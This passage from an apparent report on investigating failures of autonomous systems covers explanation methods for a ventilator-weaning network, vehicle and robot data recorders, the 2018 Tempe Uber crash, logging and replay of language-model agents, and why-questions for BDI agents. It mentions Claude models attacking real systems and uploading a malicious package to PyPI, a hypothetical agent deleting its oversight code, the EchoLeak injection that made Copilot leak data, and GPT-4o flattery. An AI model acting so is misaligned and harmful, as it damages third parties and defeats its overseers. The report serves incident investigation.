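The two categories also leave out agents that might work around a simple filter because they are intent on a task, without any wish to escape supervision. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. The two recurring problems it found were that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the most serious case,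 Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. An investigator choosing a remedy therefore also has reason to put an obstacle in the agent's way and see how it responds.

### A safety case for weaning patients off ventilators

Most discussions of explanations and safety remain general, but *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) sets out part of a safety case and marks where explanations serve as evidence. It builds on existing guidance such as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which provides safety case patterns for machine-learning components. Jia and colleagues thought such guidance set good objectives but gave too little detail on how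 to meet them.

Their system was a neural network for the ventilator task described above. Removing a patient's breathing tube (extubation) too early can force doctors to put it back urgently, and removing it too late prolongs discomfort and the risk of pneumonia. The top claim was that the network met the safety requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The network's AUC was 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. The team used that gap to justify choosing a network that nobody could read directly and explaining it afterwards.

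The first use of explanations concerned the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too soon, and the team wondered whether their records would teach the network to recommend removal too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The correct answer was to continue ventilation, and the network trained with the failed cases got it wrong. The team then used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training case counted slightly more:

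I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the network's loss, a measure of its error. The two gradients (∇) describe how the loss on the test patient and on the training patient z changes with the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive result means that giving z more weight would make the prediction for the test patient worse. Three of the fifteen training cases that most worsened the prediction were failed extubations, and among the most influential failed extubations, more worsened the prediction than improved it. The team excluded all the failed extubations. This supported the claim that the training process respected the safety requirement, but the evidence came from one test patient, and real wards will still contain patients whose extubation fails.

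The team used DeepLIFT to support the claim that the network relied on medically valid factors. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and assigns the difference to the inputs. The reference input here had every feature at its minimum. The patient's level of sedation had the highest average score over the dataset, followed by the oxygen concentration, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The ranking matched a published checklist for weaning and the views of the clinicians the team consulted.

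The last method, DiCE, generates counterfactual examples, which are altered versions of a case that reverse the prediction. The team used it to support a claim of robustness, meaning that the network did not depend too heavily on any one input. For a 78-year-old woman, the network gave continued ventilation a score of 0.93, where the threshold was 0.5. DiCE produced three altered versions that scored below the threshold, each changing at least five of the 25 inputs. All three included a successful trial of breathing unaided, a different ventilator mode and a lower airway pressure.

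Jia and colleagues present this as robustness for one patient only and leave the wider claim open. Even for her the evidence is incomplete, because DiCE generated only three examples and may have missed a smaller change. The team had not put the network into clinical use, and they say deployment would often require clinical trials as well. Still, the safety case records exactly which claim each explanation supports, so a reviewer can see that the robustness claim is weak without rejecting the rest.

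### Who needs an explanation, and when

These explanations were mainly for people deciding whether to put the network into service. A doctor at the bedside or an investigator after a death would need different ones. McDermid and colleagues set out what each role needs, distinguishing global explanations, which describe a whole model, from local ones, which concern a single output.

| Who | What for | When | Kind of explanation |
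|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Confidence in the system and compliance with the rules | Before deployment | Global, including the choice of training data |
| Company offering the service | Confidence, compliance and improvement | Before deployment | Global |
| Accident investigator | Clarity about the event, compliance and improvement | After the incident | Local and global |
| Expert user, such as a clinician | Deciding whether to accept or challenge a prediction | At the time of the decision | Local and global |
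| End user, such as a driver | Consent, control and challenge | At the time of the decision | Local |
| Person affected, such as a patient | Challenge | At the time of the decision, or later in a legal dispute | Local |

Which methods are practical depends on when the explanation is needed. DeepLIFT took one or two minutes to produce its charts on a modest computer, which is fast enough for an accident inquiry but too slow for someone in a moving car. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during a drive would help drivers much. They suggest that using a more powerful but less readable model in a car may be justifiable if investigators can still analyse its decisions after an incident.

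McDermid and colleagues point out that none of these methods can justify a decision. DeepLIFT can show that a network gave weight to age, but the developers have to justify training it on data that made age useful for prediction.

### Is tested performance enough?

Some critics think that safety assessors should focus on a system's performance rather than its reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also adopted treatments that had convincing theories behind them but later proved useless or harmful. He concludes that carefully validating a system's accuracy for a specific use matters more than explaining how it works.

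In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan questions the goal of interpretability itself. People want interpretable models as a means to something else, such as justified trust or avoiding discrimination, and she argues that they can often get it in other ways. The ventilator networks support her argument on one point. To find out whether a network treats women worse, it is more direct to compare its errors for women and men than to chart how much weight it gives to gender.

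Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot reliably support decisions about individual patients. A heat map may highlight the part of an X-ray that influenced a diagnosis, but the doctor still has to guess which feature there mattered, and she is likely to assume that it was the one she would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation instead, including at other sites, but accept that the methods can help developers troubleshoot and audit a model.

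Engineers who favour explanations concede much of this. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that explanations can give a certification authority confidence, but that concrete methods for showing an explanation to be correct are still lacking. Jia and colleagues cite studies that rated the same explanation methods differently, as well as Rudin's argument that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. Rudin recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead. On the ventilator data, the readable models Jia and colleagues tried were clearly less accurate, so using them would have meant more wrong predictions.

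The strongest objection to London's standard is that developers often can't meet it. A trial can measure whether aspirin relieves pain because relief is common and quick, and the drug stays the same afterwards. Developers can't run a comparable trial before release to show that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do, because fatal crashes are rare and software updates can change how the car drives. Validation can also miss a fault, as it would have with the pneumonia model if the test records came from any hospital that also sent asthma patients to intensive care. A trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice could have exposed the fault, but it would have put patients at risk.

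Ghassemi and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to explanations that nobody has checked. An investigator can instead treat an explanation as a hypothesis and run a counterfactual test. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating language models, takes this approach because there is no independent record of why a model acted. Its standard of evidence is agreement between separate experiments. These experiments are also performance tests, on inputs chosen to distinguish one reason from another, so London could accept them without giving up his main point.

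When a decision recurs thousands of times and its outcome is soon known, measured performance is a better guide to safety than the system's reasons. Hospitals that use a neural network to help wean patients off ventilators can count how many need the breathing tube again, and if that number is bad, a reassuring DeepLIFT chart should not outweigh it. The reasons matter more when failures are very rare or conditions are about to change. After an agent has deleted its oversight code once, the developers have a single event and no failure rate, but they still have to choose between a filter and something stronger.

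## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

When an agent deletes its oversight code, the developers can study the event only through the records they had already arranged to keep. MYCIN could answer WHY questions because its programmers had built it to keep a history tree. Designers of newer systems also have to decide, before anything goes wrong, which parts of a decision to record.

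### What a record needs to contain

To explain why the drone turned away from the lawn, an investigator needs the inputs that reached the program, such as camera frames, GPS positions and battery readings. She also needs the program's internal estimates, including whether it had marked the lawn as occupied and the remaining flight time it had calculated. If the camera frames show an empty lawn but the stored value is "occupied", the program's estimate was wrong, which she could not have learned from either record alone.

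The record should also include the options the program considered and the score it gave each one. A log of only the chosen site can't show whether the lawn scored slightly lower or was no longer among the options. She also needs a record of both the program's command and the drone's actual movement, because a gust can push a drone left while the program is steering it right.

To make a rerun possible, the record also needs the software version and settings, the random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) and the state of the surroundings. Data on the surroundings can also be used to check the program's estimates, as the car's own GPS log was in the Safe2Ditch tests. Every entry needs a timestamp, and if two devices run on separate clocks, the record needs both times.

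### From crash recorders to an ethical black box

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. A 2006 American rule let manufacturers choose whether to fit one, but required any recorder they fitted to store at least 15 items, including speed, throttle, brake use, seat belt use and when the airbags deployed. The rule's definition of event data excludes sound and video. In the European Union, new car models have had to carry a recorder since July 2022.

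Data from such a device can contradict a driver's account. After the lieutenant governor of Massachusetts crashed a government car in 2011, he said that he had not been speeding and had worn his seat belt. The recorder showed a speed of 108 mph and an unfastened belt. No device in the car could have recorded why he was driving so fast. But when software does the driving, much of the reason for what the car does is in its computer, and a recorder that stores only speed and braking doesn't capture it.

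UN rules for automated vehicles provide for a separate data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that the device stores a time-stamped flag when the driving system detects a collision, suffers a severe failure or unexpectedly hands over control. These events also trigger more detailed recording, which helps investigators work out what happened. One purpose of the device is to establish who was driving. In Great Britain, if the software was in control, legal liability falls on the company authorised to answer for it instead of the person in the car.

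The draft UN rules partly provide for recording what the software perceived. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the UN working group approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026. A correction proposed in April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event. An investigator could then use the images to compare what was in front of the car with what the software detected.

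Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box" whose records include the robot's internal states. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is plausible for a robot with explicit ethical rules, because each stored state refers to a rule that someone can read, but it is not plausible for a neural network.

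Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. A second indexes the stored data. The rest hold operational data, and new ones overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

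| Recorder | When it records | What it holds | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | A few seconds around a crash | Speed, throttle, brake use, seat belts, airbag timing | How fast was the car going? Did anyone brake? |
| DSSAD, under the draft UN rules | At events such as a collision, failure or handover, with more detail around a trigger | Who was in control, detected objects, camera images | Who was driving? What did the software detect? |
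| Ethical black box, 2022 draft | Continuously, keeping the most recent data | Sensor readings, motor commands and actual positions, images, sound, users' commands, the robot's replies, its decisions and (optionally) reasons | What did the robot do? What reason did it log? |

The decision field consists of a four-digit code and a line of text. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected". In the same record, two of its eight infrared sensors have higher readings than the others, so a reader can check the reason against the data. The check is useful because the text is only as reliable as the code that writes it, and a program that logged "obstacle detected" at every turn could still comply with the draft.

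Developers can leave the decision and the robot's software version out of the operational records, because every field is optional except the timestamps, the record's size and a checksum. There is no standard field for the options the robot rejected or for random seeds, although manufacturers can add their own fields. The checksum uses a non-cryptographic hash, which catches accidental damage but not deliberate changes, so it would be little use against an agent able to alter its own transcript.

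For motors and short-range sensors, the draft suggests one record every 2 seconds by default. That interval may suit a slow indoor robot, but a fast vehicle can reach and reverse several conclusions between records.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg at night as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, had Uber's automated driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's log.

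Reading that log requires knowing how the software predicted where an object would go. It combined the object's previous positions with the usual goal of that type of object. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. If it changed the object's classification, it discarded the previous positions. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary.

The second feature was how the software handled emergencies, which the designers defined as situations where avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If a collision was still likely after that second, the software braked if it could avoid the collision within those limits. If it couldn't,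 it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
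| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; braking held back |
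| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing. When a classification lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

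The log's speeds and the braking limits show when the car could still have stopped. At the permitted rate of increase, full braking took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up. Starting from 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s, the car would have slowed to about 15 m/s in that time. Its stopping distance, ignoring delays in the computer and brakes, would have been:

(19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6) + 15² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 42 metres

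The expression in brackets is the distance the car covers while the braking builds up, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. A correct prediction at that moment would have left room to stop within the limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and would have reached her before full braking had built up.

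By then the software correctly predicted that Herzberg would be in the car's lane, but it still held back the brakes, as its designers intended. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The designers relied on the operator in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. The crash therefore involved both a wrong prediction of Herzberg's path and a rule that led to a bad decision once the prediction was correct.

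Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is a counterfactual test of the repair, but the result comes from Uber itself.

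Volvo also tested its own emergency braking, which had been inactive because its radar might have interfered with Uber's and because the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from two systems. In simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### What speed and position would have left out

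The Volvo's factory-fitted modules also recorded the crash. Each held 8 to 15 seconds of data, which matched Uber's where the two overlapped. The car slowed from almost 45 to 39 mph as it approached Herzberg. It began slowing for a right turn at the next junction, which the software had planned 3.6 seconds before impact, when it still predicted that she would stay out of the way. Investigators who had only the Volvo's modules would have seen the drop in speed without the plan behind it, and might reasonably have concluded that the software or the operator was reacting to her.

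Video would also have been misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found visibility considerably better than in the video. According to the log, radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which a recorder that kept only the last 5 seconds would have missed.

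The speed and position data alone could not have revealed the changes in classification, the discarded positions or the one-second delay. Without the log, investigators might have blamed the darkness, the pedestrian or the operator, and left both design faults in the rest of Uber's fleet.

The operator did contribute to the crash, and here too investigators could check an explanation against records. She told them that she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the system's status. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. A camera facing her recorded her looking down from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact.

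Even with this unusually full log, a slight communication delay kept investigators from telling whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel. The log held the software's classifications and plans but not the rules connecting them, which came from information about the design. Investigators had to get both the log and the design information from Uber. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the company supplied the data summary and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. The group that prepared the report included a senior Uber employee and a Volvo technical adviser. Volvo's modules confirmed the car's speed but held no second record of how the software had classified Herzberg.

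### Records for language-model agents

A language-model agent's transcript contains its reasoning text as well as its actions, but investigators would need more than that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines what else they would need and sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information it was given. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

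They apply this scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information does not show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and outputs, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

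Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, since a language-model agent includes much ordinary software besides the model. This software, called scaffolding, assembles the model's prompts and passes its commands to tools. If it cuts off a long error message, the agent may fail to fix a bug because the decisive line never reached the model. To see that the line was missing, developers need a log of what the model received, because a log of the tool's output alone would make it look as if the model had misunderstood the message.

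They also ask for change logs covering training data, training methods and scaffolding, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem. But good records do not guarantee an answer. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with full access to its own system, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the behaviour.

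The tools an agent uses need their own records, covering each tool's version, permissions, errors, and state before, during and after use. For example, snapshots of the pages an agent visits in a web browser may not show that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

All this material may contain private information. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If someone discovers an incident after six weeks, the evidence may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such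 as when an agent can spend a user's money. But developers may also want to keep less because the records could expose them to legal claims.

### Replaying an agent's run

The transcript by itself supports a limited kind of rerun. An investigator can cut it just before the agent deleted the oversight code, give the model the same text up to that point, and let it produce the next step. She needs the complete input, including the developer's standing instructions, and the same model version and settings. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Without the original random seed, or on hardware that does not repeat calculations exactly, a single rerun may differ from the original by chance, so she has to run many. If the agent deletes the code in 1% of reruns, she needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

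To let the agent continue past that step, the investigator has to give it a computer that responds to its commands. The transcript contains only the files that the agent opened. In the rerun, the agent might open the oversight code before deciding what to do, and if it didn't open that code in the original run, the transcript has no copy of it. The investigator therefore needs a file-system snapshot, a copy of every file as it stood at that moment. A copy made after the incident would lack the oversight code, which the agent had deleted. Installed programs, permissions and running processes can matter too, so Ezell and colleagues ask for the same runtime environment as in the incident.

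Developers can save storage by taking one snapshot at the start and re-executing the logged commands up to the point of interest. This works only if every command gives the same result as before. A command that downloads the latest version of a package may fetch a newer version a week later, and the rerun will then reach a different state even though nobody changed the agent.

Live outside services cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. A search engine updates its results, a shop sells out, and a person who answered an email may answer differently or not at all. Some actions, such as a payment, should not be repeated. Developers can store each service's replies and play them back, but these cover only the requests the agent originally made. If a changed condition leads the agent to make a new request, the investigator has to simulate the service, as with a replayed drone that leaves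 its recorded path. If the provider has withdrawn the model version, she can't rerun the original agent, however good her copy of its surroundings.

### What laws and standards require

United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane keeping, has been in force since 22 January 2021 and requires a DSSAD. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted wider rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving, on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. Countries still have to bring the regulation into their own law.

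A companion text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, would govern the approval of vehicles in countries that apply it. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified those countries that the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* indicates that DSSAD data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard.

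The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to log events automatically. It also entitles people affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer might meet this requirement by explaining how it used an applicant's score, without knowing what produced the score. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

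The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that the third draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information it should use.

Two other documents come closer to calling for reasons, though neither is binding in itself. IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets levels of transparency for different audiences. At one of the levels for users, a system must be able to answer "why did you just do that?" In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to record the data needed to explain, after a flight, how an AI system behaved.

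| Rule or standard | What it requires | Events or reasons? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | A DSSAD for automated lane keeping | Events | In force since January 2021 |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | A DSSAD for automated driving generally | Events, with some of what the software perceived | Awaiting adoption, January 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, logging | Automatic logs for high-risk systems | Events | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
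| EU AI Act, explanation | An account of the system's role in certain decisions about people | Reasons for the overall decision, but not necessarily the system's own | Covers high-risk uses, whose main duties start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, incidents | Reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models | Events; the draft code also asked for root causes | Separate from the postponed high-risk duties |
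| IEEE 7001 | Graded transparency for each audience | Both, depending on the level | Voluntary standard |
| EASA guidance | Data for explaining behaviour after a flight | Events, recorded so that someone can find the reasons | Guidance, issued in 2024 |

Under the draft UN rules, the Tempe investigators could have retrieved the images and the list of detected objects through a standard interface, without waiting for Uber to supply them. The investigators would still have had to look elsewhere for the rule that discarded Herzberg's previous positions, because it was part of the software's design rather than an event during the drive.

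## Questioning systems that reason with explicit beliefs and goals

The Tempe investigators had Uber's log, but they needed design information to learn which rules connected its entries. In a rational agent, those rules are plans that people can read, so an investigator can trace the choices the agent has made and examine choices it hasn't faced yet.

### A small agent on top of ordinary control

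Many autonomous systems are built in layers, which *Verifying Autonomous Systems* divides into hardware, control and agent. The hardware includes sensors and motors. The control layer makes continuous adjustments, such as those that keep an aircraft on course. The rational agent makes the high-level choices. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the agent steps in again only if something unexpected happens or the flight needs a new decision.

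The control layer works with quantities such as airspeed, which can take infinitely many values, so engineers check it with mathematical analysis and simulation. The agent mostly works with yes-or-no facts. For example, the control layer reports when the battery's charge falls below a threshold, and the agent then stores the belief that the battery is low, without reading the voltage itself. The agent can therefore have few enough possible states for a computer to explore them all.

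The design can still include neural networks. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) confines machine learning to narrow tasks such as recognising objects in images, and leaves executive decisions to a rational agent. Developers who expect readable programs to perform worse can therefore keep neural networks for vision and still use a readable program to make decisions.

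### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

Most rational agents follow the BDI model, named after beliefs, desires (the agent's goals) and intentions. A plan has a trigger, a condition called a guard, and a list of steps. When the agent selects a plan for a goal, the goal and the plan's remaining steps form an intention.

A simple agent for the drone in the park could have four plans, all triggered by the goal of landing. It checks them in this order and uses the first whose guard is true.

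| Plan | Guard | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Descend | The drone is above the target site, and the site is not occupied | Descend |
| Approach | The target site is in reach and not occupied | Fly towards it, then pursue the goal of landing again |
| Divert from people | The target site is occupied, and another site is in reach and not occupied | Make the other site the target, then pursue the goal of landing again |
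| Divert for range | The target site is out of reach, and another site is in reach and not occupied | Make the other site the target, then pursue the goal of landing again |

The agent applies its plans by repeating a short reasoning cycle. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, describe the cycle of Gwendolen, a programming language for rational agents, in five stages:

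1. Select an intention. An agent may have several, which usually take turns.
2. Find the plans whose trigger and guard fit that intention.
3. Select one of them, by default the first in the program.
4. Carry out one step, which may change a belief, adopt a goal or issue a command.
5. Read the sensor reports and create intentions to add or remove beliefs accordingly.

Suppose the drone is flying towards the lawn when the camera software reports a person there. The agent reads the report in stage 5 and stores the belief "lawn occupied" on its next pass. On the pass after that, it returns to the goal of landing. "Descend" and "Approach" no longer apply, because both require an unoccupied target. The agent selects "Divert from people", which applies, and carries out its first step. The remaining steps take further passes, and new reports can arrive between them.

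A trace of the whole landing, leaving out the individual passes, would look like this:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent adopts the goal of landing. It believes that the lawn is the target, that both sites are in reach and that neither is occupied |
| 2 | It selects "Approach", and the drone flies towards the lawn |
| 3 | The camera software reports a person, and the agent adds the belief "lawn occupied" |
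| 4 | It selects "Divert from people" and makes the rough ground the target |
| 5 | It selects "Approach", and the drone flies towards the rough ground |
| 6 | The navigation software reports the drone's position, and the agent adds the belief "above the rough ground" |
| 7 | It selects "Descend", and the drone lands |

### Why this, and why not that?

MYCIN answered WHY questions by moving up its history tree. *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) gives precise rules for doing something similar with an agent's trace. Winikoff defines an explanation of an action as an earlier point at which a different choice would have prevented it. Most actions have many such points, so his program reports the nearest ones and lets the user ask again about each.

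Suppose the agent carried out step S as part of a plan with guard G, which it had selected for goal t. In slightly simplified form, the answer is:

why(S) = t ∧ G ∧ (¬G₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Gₖ) ∧ (S₁, …, Sⱼ succeeded)

The agent had the goal, and the plan's guard was true. The guards G₁ to Gₖ of the plans listed earlier were false, and the steps S₁ to Sⱼ before S in the plan had succeeded. If the agent had tried an earlier plan and it failed, the answer gives the reason for that failure instead of a false guard.

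An operator might ask the park drone's agent why it flew towards the rough ground at step 5. It did so because it had the goal of landing and believed that the rough ground was its target, in reach and unoccupied. It did not select "Descend", which comes earlier in the list, because the drone was not yet above the site. The operator might then ask why the rough ground was the target. "Divert from people" had made it the target at step 4, and the agent had selected that plan because it believed that the lawn was occupied and the rough ground was available. Its belief about the lawn came from the camera report at step 3. The questioning ends there, because the report came from outside the agent.

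To explain why the agent did not do something, Winikoff's program looks for a plan that contains the missing action. There are three possible explanations: the plan's guard was false, the plan failed before reaching the action, or an earlier plan succeeded, so the agent never needed this one. The drone did not land on the lawn because the guard of "Descend" requires an unoccupied site, and the lawn was occupied. It did not select "Divert for range" because it still believed the lawn was in reach. The battery therefore did not cause the turn, although it might have caused one later if the lawn had been empty.

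Questions about missing beliefs are harder. In *Debugging is explaining*, Hindriks (2012) had already proposed answering why-questions about agent programs. According to Winikoff, he treated "why did you not believe this?" as equivalent to "why did you believe the opposite?" Winikoff objects that a belief may also be missing because a step that would have added it never ran. In the park drone's program, "not occupied" means only that the agent has not stored "occupied". If the camera software crashed, the agent would treat every site as clear, and no event in the trace would show when the failure happened.

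### A false belief or a bad rule

Suppose the drone lands on the lawn next to somebody. The investigator looks up what the agent believed when it selected "Descend". If "lawn occupied" was not among its beliefs, the plan worked as written and she should examine the camera software. If it was, the fault is in the plan, and a programmer may have left the check out of the guard or applied it to the wrong site.

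Winikoff's worked example involves a bad rule of this kind. A simulated robot has to collect coloured blocks from several rooms and deliver a red, a yellow and a blue one, in that order. It delivers the first two correctly and picks up a blue block. It then goes to another blue block and tries to pick it up, but fails because it is already holding one.

The programmer asks why the robot tried to pick up the second block. The answer is that a plan's guard was true, because the block was blue, blue was the next colour, and the robot was not holding that block. He then asks why it did not go to the delivery point instead, and learns that it did so later. Next he asks why the guard was true, and finally why the robot believed that it was not holding the second block. He learns that this had been true since the start. Every belief in the chain was correct, but the guard was wrong. It checked only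 that the robot was not holding the block it was about to pick up, when it should have required that the robot was not holding any block.

A bad rule can also create a false belief. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, use a small example program for a planetary rover. One of the program's plans issues the command to drive to a waypoint and also adds the belief that the rover is there. If the wheels slipped, the belief would be false even though no sensor had made an error. An investigator who asked where the belief came from would trace it to the plan rather than a sensor report, and the repair would be changing the plan to wait for a position reading before adding the belief.

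### Answers for programmers and operators

Evidence that such questions save time comes mainly from ordinary programming. Winikoff cites Ko and Myers, whose Whyline tool answers why and why-not questions about programs written in Java and in Alice, a teaching language. Alice programmers who used the tool spent one-eighth as long debugging as those without it. In a Java test, novices with the tool were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. Winikoff demonstrates his own method on the block-collecting robot but does not measure how much time it saves.

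Why-questions can be answered only as far back as the agent's trace goes, but recording everything could slow the agent enough to change its behaviour. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, 2017) presents an efficient way to store complete agent runs. It records changes to an agent's beliefs and goals, so that a programmer can reconstruct the agent's state at any point. The same tests passed and failed whether recording was on or off.

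Operators need shorter answers than programmers do. Koeman and colleagues built a prototype for Gwendolen that answers why an agent took an action, held a belief or had a goal. A dictionary written for each application turns the program's internal terms into ordinary phrases, so that "enactRoute(route2, t2)" becomes "enact route2 with target t2". By default, an answer stops at the reason the agent selected a plan or formed an intention, and the operator can click on parts of it to ask for more. The prototype also numbers each intention. Without the numbers, if an agent alternated between steps of landing and steps of sending a status report, the prototype might use one task to explain a step of the other.

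Koeman and colleagues tried the prototype on an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route according to the wind and how much risk it can accept. The agent's developers said informally that the explanations would be useful to the intended users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting rigs, but the developers already knew the program. The prototype did not yet answer why-not questions, which an operator surprised by a route might well want to ask.

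Dennis and Oren's method helps when the operator has a mistaken idea of how the agent works. It treats an explanation as a dialogue between two participants, each with their own account of the agent's plans and what it perceived. One participant asks why the agent did or did not take an action. The other answers with a plan, a belief or a sensor report, which the first can accept or challenge. They continue until they find where their accounts differ or agree that the accounts match.

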